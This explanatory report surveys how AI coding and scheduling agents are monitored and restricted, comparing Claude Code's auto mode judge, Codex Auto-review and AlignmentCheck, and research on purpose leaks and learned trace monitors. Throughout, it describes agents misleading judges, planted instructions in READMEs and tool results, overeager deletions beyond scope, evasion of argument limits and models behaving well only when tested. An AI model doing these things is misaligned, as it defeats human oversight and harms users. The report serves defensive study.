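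Specific entries can also reduce protection. Once an operator names the production machines, the rules cover only those machines, instead of any machine with `prod` in its name. A company that lists two of its three production machines may therefore leave the third less protected than it was by default.

Developers can also override some of their organisation's restrictions in auto mode, which combines the organisation's entries with each developer's own. They can't delete the organisation's soft blocks, but they can write exceptions to them. An organisation that wants a restriction that developers can't override needs a hard block or a deny rule.

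### Drafting the description from past sessions

Few people enjoy writing such descriptions, so Claude Code can draft one. The command `/auto-mode-setup` reads the project's instructions, README and configuration files, the servers linked to the project, and the user's existing settings. It also collects the names of machines, storage and commands from what Claude ran in recent sessions, but it never reads the user's messages. With the user's permission, it adds the first word of each command in their shell history and the names of other repositories on the machine. The user then accepts or rejects the draft as a whole and can edit it afterwards.

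This resembles the methods that plant engineers use. Like invariant mining, it looks for regularities in records of past work, and like INVARLLM, it combines them with documents. But most of the entries are simpler than a mined invariant. "The wash pump runs only during washing" links an action to a condition, while a typical trust entry records only that a storage folder belongs to the company. The user's request has to establish when the agent should write there.

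Errors also have different consequences. If a plant's mining program mistakes a coincidence for a rule, the usual result is a false alarm, which someone notices. If the setup command mistakes an outside server for a company one, the judge becomes less likely to block data sent there, and no alarm is raised. Plant engineers can also set minimum values for support and confidence. The setup command relies on a person to check a list, possibly just after several blocks, since that is when Claude Code offers to run the command.

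As with TraceAegis, past mistakes can carry over. If Claude uploaded files to the wrong place last week, that address is part of the material used to write the draft. A stranger may also have written the project's README, and could use it to pass off their own server as an internal one. The user might catch this, but the draft would look much like one based on accurate information.

### Who may brief the judge

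A judge that believes whatever it reads is easy to mislead, so auto mode restricts who can write to it. When Claude Code sends a request to the judge, it includes the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups such as file searches. It removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tools. (In many sessions, Anthropic's server now carries out the review instead.)

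Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the judge's input because a capable agent could use it to mislead the judge, for example by claiming that the user had approved something earlier. It removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in web pages and files. If such a page causes the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the judge can still detect that the user didn't ask for this, even though it never receives the page. Anthropic also tried giving the judge the full transcript, which made it worse at catching overeager actions.

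The drawback of hiding tool results from the judge is that it can't trace where a value came from. If the agent tries to delete job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the judge can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a query from one it made up. Similarly, if the agent has just run a command whose output shows that a repository is public, the judge can't see that output. It treats the repository as private unless other evidence, such as the repository's name or the user's own message, indicates otherwise.

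The judge also can't read the manager's email, so it can't distinguish a step that the manager asked for from one that the agent invented.

The judge also cannot see what an existing program will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the build folder, but in another it removes the source code and the entire history. The user asked for the command in both cases, and its text is identical.

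Wu and colleagues built a judge that first runs the command in a sealed copy of the project and reads a report of the effects. On 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool, replacing auto mode's judge with this one cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. The method is less useful for actions with effects outside the project, such as sending an email, which can't be undone.

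Auto mode gets some of the missing facts from software that the agent doesn't control. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and reports to the judge whether there is any. A company can also add a small program that attaches a note to a tool's result, and the judge reads the note but not the result. If the user asked the agent to "cancel my job", the note could name the job's owner.

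In other cases, auto mode makes the agent put the missing fact into the command. For example, the judge blocks a forced deletion of a folder when the command gives only a variable such as `$VAR` and the variable's value doesn't appear in anything the judge can read. Claude can fix this in one retry by writing out the path, which the judge can then compare with the request.

The judge also ignores auto mode settings inside a project's folder, because anyone who publishes a project could include rules that approve their own attack, and a build program could write such rules too. It trusts only the servers linked to the project when the session began, so the agent can't make a new server trusted by linking it. This is less convenient for honest teams, which can't share one set of rules through the project and have to distribute them through the organisation's managed settings or have each developer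 copy them.

The project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, is an exception. The judge reads it even though it sits in the project's folder, so a line such as "never force push" applies to both Claude and the judge. This is useful when a colleague wrote the file, but a stranger could use it to address the judge directly, and it is hard to see why the file deserves more trust than the settings beside it.

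### When an agent delegates

A coding agent may hand parts of a job to subagents. A subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so anything in that instruction looks authorised. If the main agent misread "clean up old branches" and told a subagent to "delete these twelve remote branches", the judge watching the subagent would see an instruction that exactly matched the deletion.

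Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while the judge can still compare it with what the user wrote. It then reviews each of the subagent's actions in the usual way. When the subagent finishes, the judge reviews its work and report before the main agent reads the report, in case something the subagent read had redirected the subagent. The judge also reviews messages that agents send one another.

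Each of these checks takes time, and the handover can still lose information. Suppose the user said to leave the billing service alone, and the main agent asks a subagent to "fix the failing tests". That instruction omits the restriction but looks harmless, so it may pass. IntentCap avoids this by giving the subagent a narrower version of the main agent's permissions, which code can enforce. The check at the end is also fairly weak, because if the judge finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

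### AlignmentCheck and Auto-review

Other companies have built judges that read more of the agent's record. Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, part of an open-source set of agent safeguards called LlamaFirewall, uses a language model guided by a few worked examples. The model reads the whole trace, including the agent's reasoning, and looks for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's stated objective. The reasoning may reveal a planted goal while each action still looks innocent. But the judge also reads the agent's justifications, which Anthropic removes from its own judge's input in case they persuade it.

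Meta designed AlignmentCheck mainly to catch hijacked agents. Checking an agent against the user's goal may not catch overeager behaviour, such as deleting the remote branches, because an overeager agent is still pursuing that goal.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, which relies more on a sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files, edit one part of the disk and run local commands without asking anyone. To go further, for example to use the network, it needs permission from a separate Codex agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with a snapshot from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue,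 and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore check who owns a job before approving its deletion, which auto mode's judge can't do from the transcript alone. But reading tool results exposes the reviewer to any hostile text they contain.

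| | Auto mode | Auto-review | AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits | The whole run as it proceeds |
| Agent's own words | Removed | Visible updates, but not hidden reasoning | Included, with the reasoning |
| Tool results | Removed, apart from notes added by other software | Included where relevant | Included |
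| Standard of comparison | The request, the block rules and the description of the environment | The user's intent, the environment and a security policy | The user's stated objective |

When Auto-review denies an action, the user can approve only one retry of that exact action, and the retry must still pass review. Organisations can rewrite part of Auto-review's policy. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first, because a reviewer that learns to approve many noisy requests is less effective as a safeguard.

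The sandbox leaves the reviewer with far fewer actions to check, but it also means the reviewer doesn't see most of what the agent does. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the damage in their tests happened inside the workspace, where it wouldn't have triggered a review. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn against relying on the reviewer to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox.

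## The case for restricting agents because monitors cannot always see purpose

Mined rules, task policies and judge models all rely on a monitor finding something wrong with an agent's run. Some security researchers argue that an agent can use information for a purpose nobody permitted and still produce a run in which every step looks proper. Because closer monitoring won't reliably catch such a breach, they argue that people should make agents safe mainly by limiting what agents can see and do.

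### An action's purpose depends on the plan behind it

The argument began with privacy rules for people, such as limits on what a hospital may use a patient's record for. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, hold that an action is for a purpose if and only if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

In one example, a physician takes an X-ray at a hospital and can send it to his own private practice, which offers a special test for bone damage. He says he sends it to reach a diagnosis, but he also profits from the test. To check his claim, an auditor models his choices. In nine cases out of ten, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis. In the tenth he needs the special test, which works 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points, and each step of delay multiplies that value by γ, a number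 below 1.

Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear but the physician sent it anyway. A diagnosis straight after the X-ray would have been worth 12γ, but sending it first cut this to 12γ². Nobody planning only for treatment would have done that, so the auditor has found a violation. Suppose instead that the X-ray was unclear. Sending it was the best plan for treatment, but a physician who only wanted the money would have sent it too. That physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability", because the log records his actions but not his plan.

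Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether people understand purpose in this way. They analysed answers from 187 people about a case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist, under a policy that allows this only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was to save money and the treatment succeeded anyway, 71% said the case worker had broken it. The scenarios stated the plan outright, which may have steered the answers, and auditors and monitors seldom have that information.

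*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz et al., 2013) extends the account from actions to information. In its example, an advertising network promises not to use visitors' gender to choose advertisements, but the database it consults includes gender. The network has three advertisements. The first scores 9 points with women and 3 with men, the second scores 7 with everyone, and the third scores 3 with women and 9 with men. To keep its promise, the network has to plan as if it didn't know the visitor's gender. If half the visitors are women, the first and third advertisements average 6 points each, so the network should always show the second. An auditor who finds the first advertisement in the log therefore has good grounds to investigate.

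But suppose the second advertisement comes in two equally good versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. A network that ignores gender could choose either version, so no single visit looks wrong. To detect the difference, the auditor has to compare what women see with what men see. An agent can therefore hide a forbidden use of information whenever several actions serve its purpose equally well.

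### A scheduling assistant and a confidential interview

Useful AI agents are free to make many choices. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. She allows it to share when she is free or busy, but not why. The assistant can read her whole calendar, including the reasons.

The assistant offers the user's colleagues slot 10 in a run where a busy slot in her calendar holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where the same busy slot holds a confidential interview. Both slots are free in both runs, so each offer is true and within the user's permission. But if the interview caused the change, the assistant has used information that its purpose didn't allow, and a colleague who knew the pattern could learn about the interview from the offer.

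Pandey and colleagues turn this into a condition on pairs of runs. If two runs start from the same request and the same permitted information, the agent must disclose the same things in both. For any two runs t and t′ of the agent,

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| low(t) | The declared purpose and other ordinary inputs | The request to schedule a meeting |
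| hi(t) | The sensitive context the agent can read | The calendar with its reasons |
| D | The part of that context the purpose permits | Free or busy |
| obs(t) | What the agent discloses | The message to colleagues |
| α | The parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy | The slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient |

Somebody has to choose D and α for each kind of task, and Pandey and colleagues accept that this can take a lot of judgment.

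A plant's rule that the wash pump runs only during washing is much easier to check than the purpose condition. One row of the log can show that the pump rule was broken, but no single run is enough to show that the purpose condition was.

### Why one run is never enough

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, catches no breach of the purpose condition. The proof takes four steps:

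1. Pick any run, and imagine an agent that can produce only this run. The only comparison available is between the run and itself, and a run always discloses the same things as itself. That agent therefore satisfies the condition.
2. If the monitor raised an alarm on this run, the alarm would be false for that agent. A monitor that never raises false alarms must therefore let the run pass.
3. The choice of run made no difference, so the monitor must let every run pass.
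4. A monitor that lets every run pass catches nothing.

In the calendar example, an assistant that always offers slot 11 is innocent, but it sends the same message as the leaking assistant. A more capable judge model can't tell the two apart either, because the proof holds however the monitor reaches its verdict.

The proof also shows a gap in Siu and colleagues' definition of contextual security. They say that an action's context "captures everything relevant to an authorization decision", but a monitor could have the full context of the run that offered slot 11, including the interview, and still be unable to determine what the assistant would have offered without the interview.

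Never raising a false alarm is a demanding standard, though. Most people would want an alarm if an assistant's written reasoning included "offer slot 11 to hint at the interview", even though an agent that always wrote this and always offered slot 11 would technically satisfy the condition. The proof rules out a perfect monitor of single runs, but it doesn't show how bad an imperfect one has to be.

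### How judge models did with one run and with two

Pandey and colleagues tested nine judge models on ten versions of the calendar problem, three times each. When the models received the actions one at a time, eight of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, blocked nothing in any of their 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but also in one of 30 harmless trials, so this was probably general caution. All nine blocked an obvious breach, forwarding material to an outsider, every time, so they weren't simply permissive.

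When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the breach in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The first result adds little to the proof, since each action was innocent on its own. The second is more useful because it suggests that most recent models can spot the difference when they can compare two runs. But Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged harmless pairs. Two runs can also differ because of an innocent tie-break, as they point out about a similar test in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents.

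Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out how well an imperfect monitor of single runs can do. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of breaches it catches and the share of proper runs it allows:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the runs of a leaking system differ from those of a proper one. It is 0 if both systems produce the same runs equally often, and 1 if they have no runs in common. Suppose a proper assistant offers slot 11 in 20% of its runs and slot 10 in the rest, while an assistant influenced by the interview offers slot 11 in 70%. TV is 0.5, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 75%. A monitor achieves this by flagging every offer of slot 11, which catches 70% of the leaking runs but flags 20% of the proper ones.

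Xu tested nine fairly old language models on conversations in which an assistant might give one customer another customer's data. When the wrong value looked as plausible as the right one (a total variation distance of 0), the models scored 50.5%, about the same as chance. They scored 50.4% when told to imagine a second run and compare it with the first. The score rose to 65.8% when they received a real second run, made with the other customer's data changed, and to 90.0% when they also had a rule for comparing the two.

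The models also missed breaches that were visible in a single run. When the assistant gave a value that was plainly the wrong kind, such as "O+" for a delivery address, they averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Xu added a sentence asking seven of the models whether the value was the right kind for the field, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Some failures of single-run monitors therefore come from poor instructions, which are much easier to fix than the lack of a second run.

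### Giving the agent less to read

Developers can also prevent the breach instead of trying to detect it. In the calendar example, a small program could replace every entry with "free" or "busy" before the assistant reads the calendar. The assistant would then receive the same input whether the busy slot held a meeting or an interview, so the interview couldn't influence the offer. Pandey and colleagues note that this requires an extra execution and hides details the assistant might have put to good use.

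Data protection law already contains a principle that *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. Lawmakers and engineers developed such ideas for stored data and single releases of data, whereas an agent may disclose information at every step of a task.

Agents don't follow the principle well by themselves. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave 20 everyday tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, all older models. Between 81% and 88% of their tool calls contained private information that the tool didn't need. Instructions to protect privacy reduced that share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

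Li and Xu's remedy is a program that rewrites each tool call before it is sent. If a user asks about the weather near her oncologist, the weather service receives "New York, NY" instead of the name and address of a cancer hospital. On 307 calls, the program reduced a score for unnecessary exposure by 81% to 92%, and every call remained valid, though a valid call does not necessarily mean a finished task. This is good evidence that agents can often work with less data.

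However, the program limits what the tools receive, not what the agent reads. An offer of slot 11 contains nothing private to remove, so the scheduling assistant's message would go out unchanged. To prevent a breach of purpose, the limit has to apply before the agent sees the data.

### Comparing runs, or accepting false alarms

If the assistant does need the full calendar, an auditor can copy the calendar, change only the reason for a busy slot, run the assistant on both versions and compare the offers. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found no leak in 80 episodes, which makes a true leak rate above 3.7% unlikely. The model also refused to forward material to an outsider in all ten trials with a planted instruction. In another test, it stayed within a narrow permission to share in all ten trials.

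Their first analysis seemed to show a leak. When they read the raw messages, they found that the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their program had been counting a particular word, and the phrasing happened to differ between the two. An auditor who compares the wrong feature of two runs can therefore wrongly accuse an agent.

Xu measured this problem in the customer-data tests. A narrow comparison, which checked only the value the customer had asked for, caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. A broad comparison caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

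An agent may also answer the same request differently each time, so an auditor needs repeated runs to detect the effect of a hidden reason. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. If the hidden reason changes the offer in one run out of ten, the auditor needs on the order of 100 runs with each version of the calendar, and nearer 10,000 if it changes the offer in one run out of a hundred. So many runs may be practical for an audit before release, but not while a user waits for a meeting time. An agent that detects the test could also behave well during it.

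Pandey and colleagues conclude from the clean audit that Claude was safe because of how the model behaved, and that no monitor of single runs could have confirmed this without risking false alarms. A later model might behave differently, so each new model would need its own audit.

The last option is to accept false alarms. A monitor could block every message that the assistant sends after reading the reasons in the calendar. This would stop every leak through those messages, but the assistant could never propose a meeting. A person could review the blocked messages, but would face the same problem as the judge models, because each message looks fine.

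### Sandboxes and locked doors

Advocates of restriction also object more generally that nobody can be sure what a model-based monitor will decide. Simon Willison, a software developer, made this case on 24 March 2026, the day Anthropic introduced auto mode. He wrote that he was unconvinced by defences against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He trusts fixed rules much more, and wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses them to restrict files and network connections.

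Willison's example was an attack that same morning through LiteLLM, a software package that many programmers install. Auto mode's default rules let an agent install packages that a project already lists, so they wouldn't have stopped it from installing a tampered version of one. A sandbox might not have stopped the installation either, but if it blocked network access, the malicious code couldn't have sent stolen passwords anywhere.

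The two approaches needn't be rivals. Before auto mode existed, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) had announced two Claude Code features built on sandboxing.

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, apply similar reasoning to companies that run many agents. They argue that an agent can't reliably block its own leaks, because an attacker who misleads the agent also misleads the defence. They would put a separate program beside each agent to intercept everything it sends and apply rules that the agent can't reach or change. By default the agent could send nothing, and each task would grant it narrow, revocable permissions, much like IntentCap's leases.

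Tran and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules of this kind can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. Like task policies, such rules also work best when a company knows its workflows in advance. Tran and colleagues therefore add a second component, close to a judge model, that considers the context of harder cases. They admit that an attacker might mislead this component through the context the agent supplies.

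A sandbox doesn't solve the calendar problem by itself either. If its rules let the assistant read the full calendar and send email, the assistant can leak the interview through the slot it chooses, and fixed rules will allow this every time. The sandbox helps only if it keeps the assistant from seeing why times are blocked.

### What a single run does reveal

The main reply to the case for restriction comes from the same analysis. Pandey and colleagues sort breaches into eight kinds and conclude that a monitor with the right records can detect seven of them in a single run. These include actions outside the task intent, disclosures beyond the user's consent, and the use of delegated authority that nobody has rechecked. Detecting one of the seven, the flow of labelled data to a forbidden place, means accepting some false alarms. The eighth kind, the hidden influence in the calendar example,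 requires a comparison between runs.

Some of the seven look hard at first. Suppose a user lets an assistant reveal up to four of her free slots to a client, and it offers two different slots in each of three emails. Each email is within the limit, but together they reveal six slots. A monitor that keeps a running total can block the third email, but one that judges each email separately will miss the breach.

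Pandey and colleagues tested such a monitor on a calendar task with Qwen3-30B, a small open model, as the agent. They ran the task 60 times under each condition:

| Monitor | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Checks the total disclosed so far | 0 of 60 |

The check on the total also blocked none of the 120 runs in two harmless control tasks. Checking each action against the purpose made no measurable difference, because every disclosure served it. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the consent even without a monitor, so how often agents do so depends heavily on the model. The test also gave the monitor a clear limit to count against, which it wouldn't have if a user said only "share a few times that work".

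Most of the incidents that worry developers are of the detectable kinds. For example, an agent that deletes remote branches after a vague request breaches task intent, and all the evidence is in one run, though a monitor may misread it. Nobody has measured how often agents commit the undetectable kind of breach in realistic work with many tools, and Pandey and colleagues name measuring this as the next step. The clean audit of Claude gives some reason to think such breaches may be rare when nobody provokes them, but it covered only one model on one kind of task, which isn't enough to be sure.

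Restriction also makes agents less useful. In an example by Tschantz and colleagues, an advertising network earns 9 points per visitor if it uses gender and 7 if it doesn't, so it loses 22% of the value by keeping its promise not to use gender. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", and says that any task needing access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Many coding tasks need one or the other, even just to download a package.

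Restricting the scheduling assistant deprives the user of some help. She might be glad if it kept the hour after an interview free so that she could rest. An assistant that sees only "busy" can't do this. If it sees the reasons and keeps the hour free, it breaches the purpose condition, because the interview has changed the times it offers. To get that help, she would have to let the assistant use the reasons and accept that her colleagues may sometimes guess them.

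## Whether agent behaviour repeats enough for learned rules to hold

A water plant does the same few things every day. Each pump has one job and engineers seldom add a new valve, so a few weeks of records cover most of what the plant will do next month, apart from rare events such as a bearing test. A general-purpose agent might fix a bug in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon, using a tool that its user connected in between. Sequeira and Iqbal describe agents as creating new functions from plain-language instructions, though they also expect an agent built for one purpose to use its tools in only a few sequences.

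Both descriptions fit some agents. But a learned rule can protect an agent's authorised scope only if the behaviour that repeats is also what determines whether an action is authorised.

### Building a machine from traces

The best evidence that agents repeat themselves comes from Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They turn traces into finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is a set of states with permitted moves between them, like a map of stations and the lines that connect them. The method has four steps:

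1. Map each step of a trace to a symbol, such as `search` or `edit`, and discard the rest of the step.
2. Build a prefix tree. Every trace becomes a path from a common root, and two traces share a branch for as long as their symbols match.
3. Merge all the points in the tree that end in the same symbol into one state.
4. Drop any move that occurs only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state.

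Take a short coding trace:

user → search → edit → search → execute

The prefix tree is a root followed by five points in a line. Two of those points end in `search`, so the program merges them. This leaves five states (start, user, search, edit and execute) and five permitted moves:

start → user, user → search, search → edit, edit → search, search → execute

Searching and editing now form a loop. The machine accepts an agent that repeats the loop ten times, and one that searches and then executes code without editing, although neither sequence is in the records. It doesn't fully accept user → search → edit → execute, because the only recorded agent never went straight from editing to executing. It can follow three of those four steps, which gives the trace a "replay fitness" of 0.75.

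One trace is not enough, because it can miss moves as common as running code straight after editing it. Step 4 also needs many traces, because it removes any move that occurs only once, and nearly every move in a single trace does. With a large collection, this removal gives some protection against odd runs, whereas in TraceAegis one out-of-order run could erase an ordering rule. A move that occurs twice stays, even if thousands of traces show a different one.

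### Where the figure of 693 traces comes from

Cho and colleagues estimate how many traces the method needs. Suppose the complete machine has r moves, and each appears in at least a share p of all traces. The chance that a particular move appears in none of N traces is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is no more than e^(−pN). The chance that at least one of the r moves is missing is therefore at most r × e^(−pN). To keep this chance below δ, the program needs

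N ≥ (1 ÷ p) × ln(r ÷ δ)

For the coding agent SWE-agent, the machine has 51 moves. If each appears in at least 1% of traces and a 5% chance of missing one is acceptable, then

N ≥ 100 × ln(51 ÷ 0.05) = 100 × 6.93 ≈ 693

After 240 SWE-agent traces, the machine could follow 99% of the steps in new ones, but rare commands kept turning up until about trace 1,200. The remaining 1% matters a great deal. To catch moves that appear in only one trace in a thousand, the program would need about 6,930 traces.

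The formula also assumes that traces are independent draws from an unchanging mix of work. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between traces raises the number needed by only about 11% on average, but that finding doesn't cover changes in the mix, such as when a user starts giving the agent a different kind of job.

### Which parts of a run repeat

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets of agents writing code, browsing the web, operating computers and phones, or serving customers. The machines had 7 to 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in traces kept back for testing.

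The small number of states mostly reflects how many symbols the researchers chose, because the method always produces one state per symbol plus a start state. Better evidence of regularity is that the machines rejected all random traces and at least 99.9% of real traces with their steps shuffled. In the three datasets where Cho and colleagues measured predictability, knowing the previous step removed between 51% and 68% of the uncertainty about the next one.

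Whole runs repeat much less. Of the coding traces, 82% followed a unique path. Cho and colleagues count only five different paths in 1,824 telecom support runs, which would make that agent about as regular as an industrial plant. That count is hard to reconcile with their finding that the machine predicted the next step correctly only 61.8% of the time for telecom, compared with 72.6% for retail. They may have counted the paths using coarser symbols.

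So the repetition is mostly in which step directly follows which. A state machine that records only this can't enforce a rule such as "never email an outsider after reading a customer's record", because its state no longer includes the reading once another step comes in between. It is also poor at detecting skipped steps. When Cho and colleagues deleted one step from telecom traces, 39% of the altered traces still fitted the machine perfectly.

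The results across language models are more encouraging. On a customer service benchmark called tau2-bench, one machine built from the runs of four models could follow all of them completely. That test is fairly easy, since the machine had learned from all four. But when Cho and colleagues built a machine from one model's runs and replayed another's, it still followed 96% to 99% of the steps on average. Sanna's timing-sensitive detectors failed a similar test. The order of steps seems to depend more on the tools and tasks than on the model, so learned rules about order may still hold when a company replaces its model but keeps its workflow.

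### A failed task is not an unauthorised action

Cho and colleagues also used the machines to predict which runs would fail. They measured how well the predictions worked with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

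Predictions of whether a run would succeed scored 0.94 at best, on telecom support, and 0.77 at worst on real traces. Replay fitness, which measures how well a run fits the state machine, scored about 0.50, so it did not predict success on its own. The useful signals were how unusual each move was, how long the messages were in each state, and how often errors occurred there. Failed SWE-agent runs went round loops 55 times on average, compared with 25 for successful ones.

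A live monitor based on such loops caught 95.5% of failing SWE-agent runs about a third of the way through, with a precision of 85.9%. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have given nearly the same precision.

Failing at a task is also different from exceeding its authorised scope. A coding agent that spends an hour on a broken test may fail without touching anything it shouldn't, while an agent that deletes every old branch, including remote ones outside its scope, finishes quickly and without errors. A monitor that detects loops and errors would flag the first agent but miss the second.

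One of the datasets, ATBench, does label runs as safe or unsafe, and the method scored 0.89 on it. This is the most relevant of the prediction results, but it shows only that unsafe runs in one benchmark tend to look different from safe ones, not that the machine can identify what a user permitted.

### What the symbols leave out

The mapping to symbols is where authorised scope gets lost. Cho and colleagues grouped SWE-agent's 175 raw commands into seven categories, such as searching, editing and executing. With labels this broad, pushing code to a private repository and pushing it to a public one can be the same symbol. So can deleting a local branch and deleting a remote one:

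| What the agent does | Possible symbols |
|---|---|
| Lists the branches, then deletes a local one | search → execute |
| Lists the branches, then deletes a remote one | search → execute |

Both runs fit the machine equally well. More traces can't fix this, because the program discarded the difference before it built the tree.

Finer symbols are the obvious remedy, but they require more data. With 24 symbols there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible moves. If an engineer replaces one symbol with 50 that each name a different repository, the total rises to 73 symbols and 73 × 73 = 5,329 possible moves, many of which will be too rare to learn. Woo and colleagues had the same difficulty when they divided a plant's records into too many contexts. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger set of actions would make their machines less compact and the estimates for each state less reliable.

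*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) uses a language model to guide the choice of symbols, which could help preserve distinctions that matter. But it uses the resulting state machines to explain how a penetration-testing agent attacks 12 vulnerable computers, and a good summary of a strategy can still omit whether a target was in scope.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much worse detectors perform without the text of tool calls and replies. In his main dataset, most attacks change the arguments and replies but leave the choice and order of tools much the same. Detectors that used only the tool's name, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the reply had an AUROC of 0.64. With a numerical summary of the text, the same kind of detector reached 0.92, and a simpler classifier reached 0.975.

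In one test run, the detector read the content but still caught only 21 of 57 attacks (37%) that altered arguments alone, compared with 87% of those that altered both arguments and replies. Zavrak explains that swapping one file path for another barely changes the summary of the text. This is a serious weakness for monitoring scope, because the wrong repository's name is usually very similar to the right one's.

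### Adding limits on the arguments

Some learned monitors keep the tool arguments. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns policies that combine tool order with constraints on individual attributes. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a monitor whose states record the current tool and up to three previous ones. Each transition between states also has limits learned from normal runs: a range for numbers, a list for categories, and for text a requirement that it be close in meaning to earlier values.

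In one test, Dang spliced 1,000 data thefts onto normal sequences. Only 14 matched a permitted order of tools, and the limits on arguments blocked all 14. But when an attacker rephrased text with synonyms, 18% of attempts got past the limits on meaning. Dang concludes that the final defence must be an exact list of permitted values for sensitive arguments, such as email addresses.

A list of this kind restores some of the information about scope that symbols leave out, but it only records where the agent has sent things before. If the agent emailed a supplier last month, the supplier's address is on the list today, even if today's task doesn't involve that supplier.

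Praetor also did better where work was more regular. In customer service, system administration and database administration, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 79% without a defence. Including travel planning and research, which are more open-ended, raised the average to 5.6%, which implies about 10.7% for those two. Praetor made 2% of ordinary tasks fail. Dang designed it for agents with one narrow role, and expects more ordinary tasks to fail if the work is open-ended.

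### How detectors cope with new tools and new benchmarks

All these results come from tests chosen by people proposing a method. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) propose no detector of their own but audit eleven earlier evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Agent-Sentry and Praetor. They found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and that six of the eleven evaluations had no test on a second benchmark.

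They then ran the missing tests. Their main training data was AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces from five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medicine) that share no tools. Their second benchmark was a set of 2,294 hijacked and 392 normal runs of five language models on AgentDojo. They set each trained detector's alarm threshold using only training data, as a company would have to. They also tested Meta's judge model, AlignmentCheck, which needs no training.

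The table gives AUROC for five of the detectors. For the third column, Abbasi and colleagues trained on four domains and tested on the fifth, so every tool was new to the trained detectors.

| Detector | Familiar tools | All tools new | Tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| General measures, such as length of run and of tool replies | 0.83 | 0.79–0.90 | 0.48 |
| The same, plus how often each tool appears | 0.88 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.47 |
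| The same general measures, plus the order of tools | 0.94 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.51 |
| All the text in the trace | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.52 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 0.86 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.93 |

The detector that used the order of tools beat the two simpler detectors when the tools were familiar, but did worse than both when the tools were new. Abbasi and colleagues also hid familiar tool names a few at a time, and the advantage of familiar names had disappeared by the time about half were hidden. With all of them hidden, the order-based detector wrongly flagged 74% of harmless runs, up from 4.5%.

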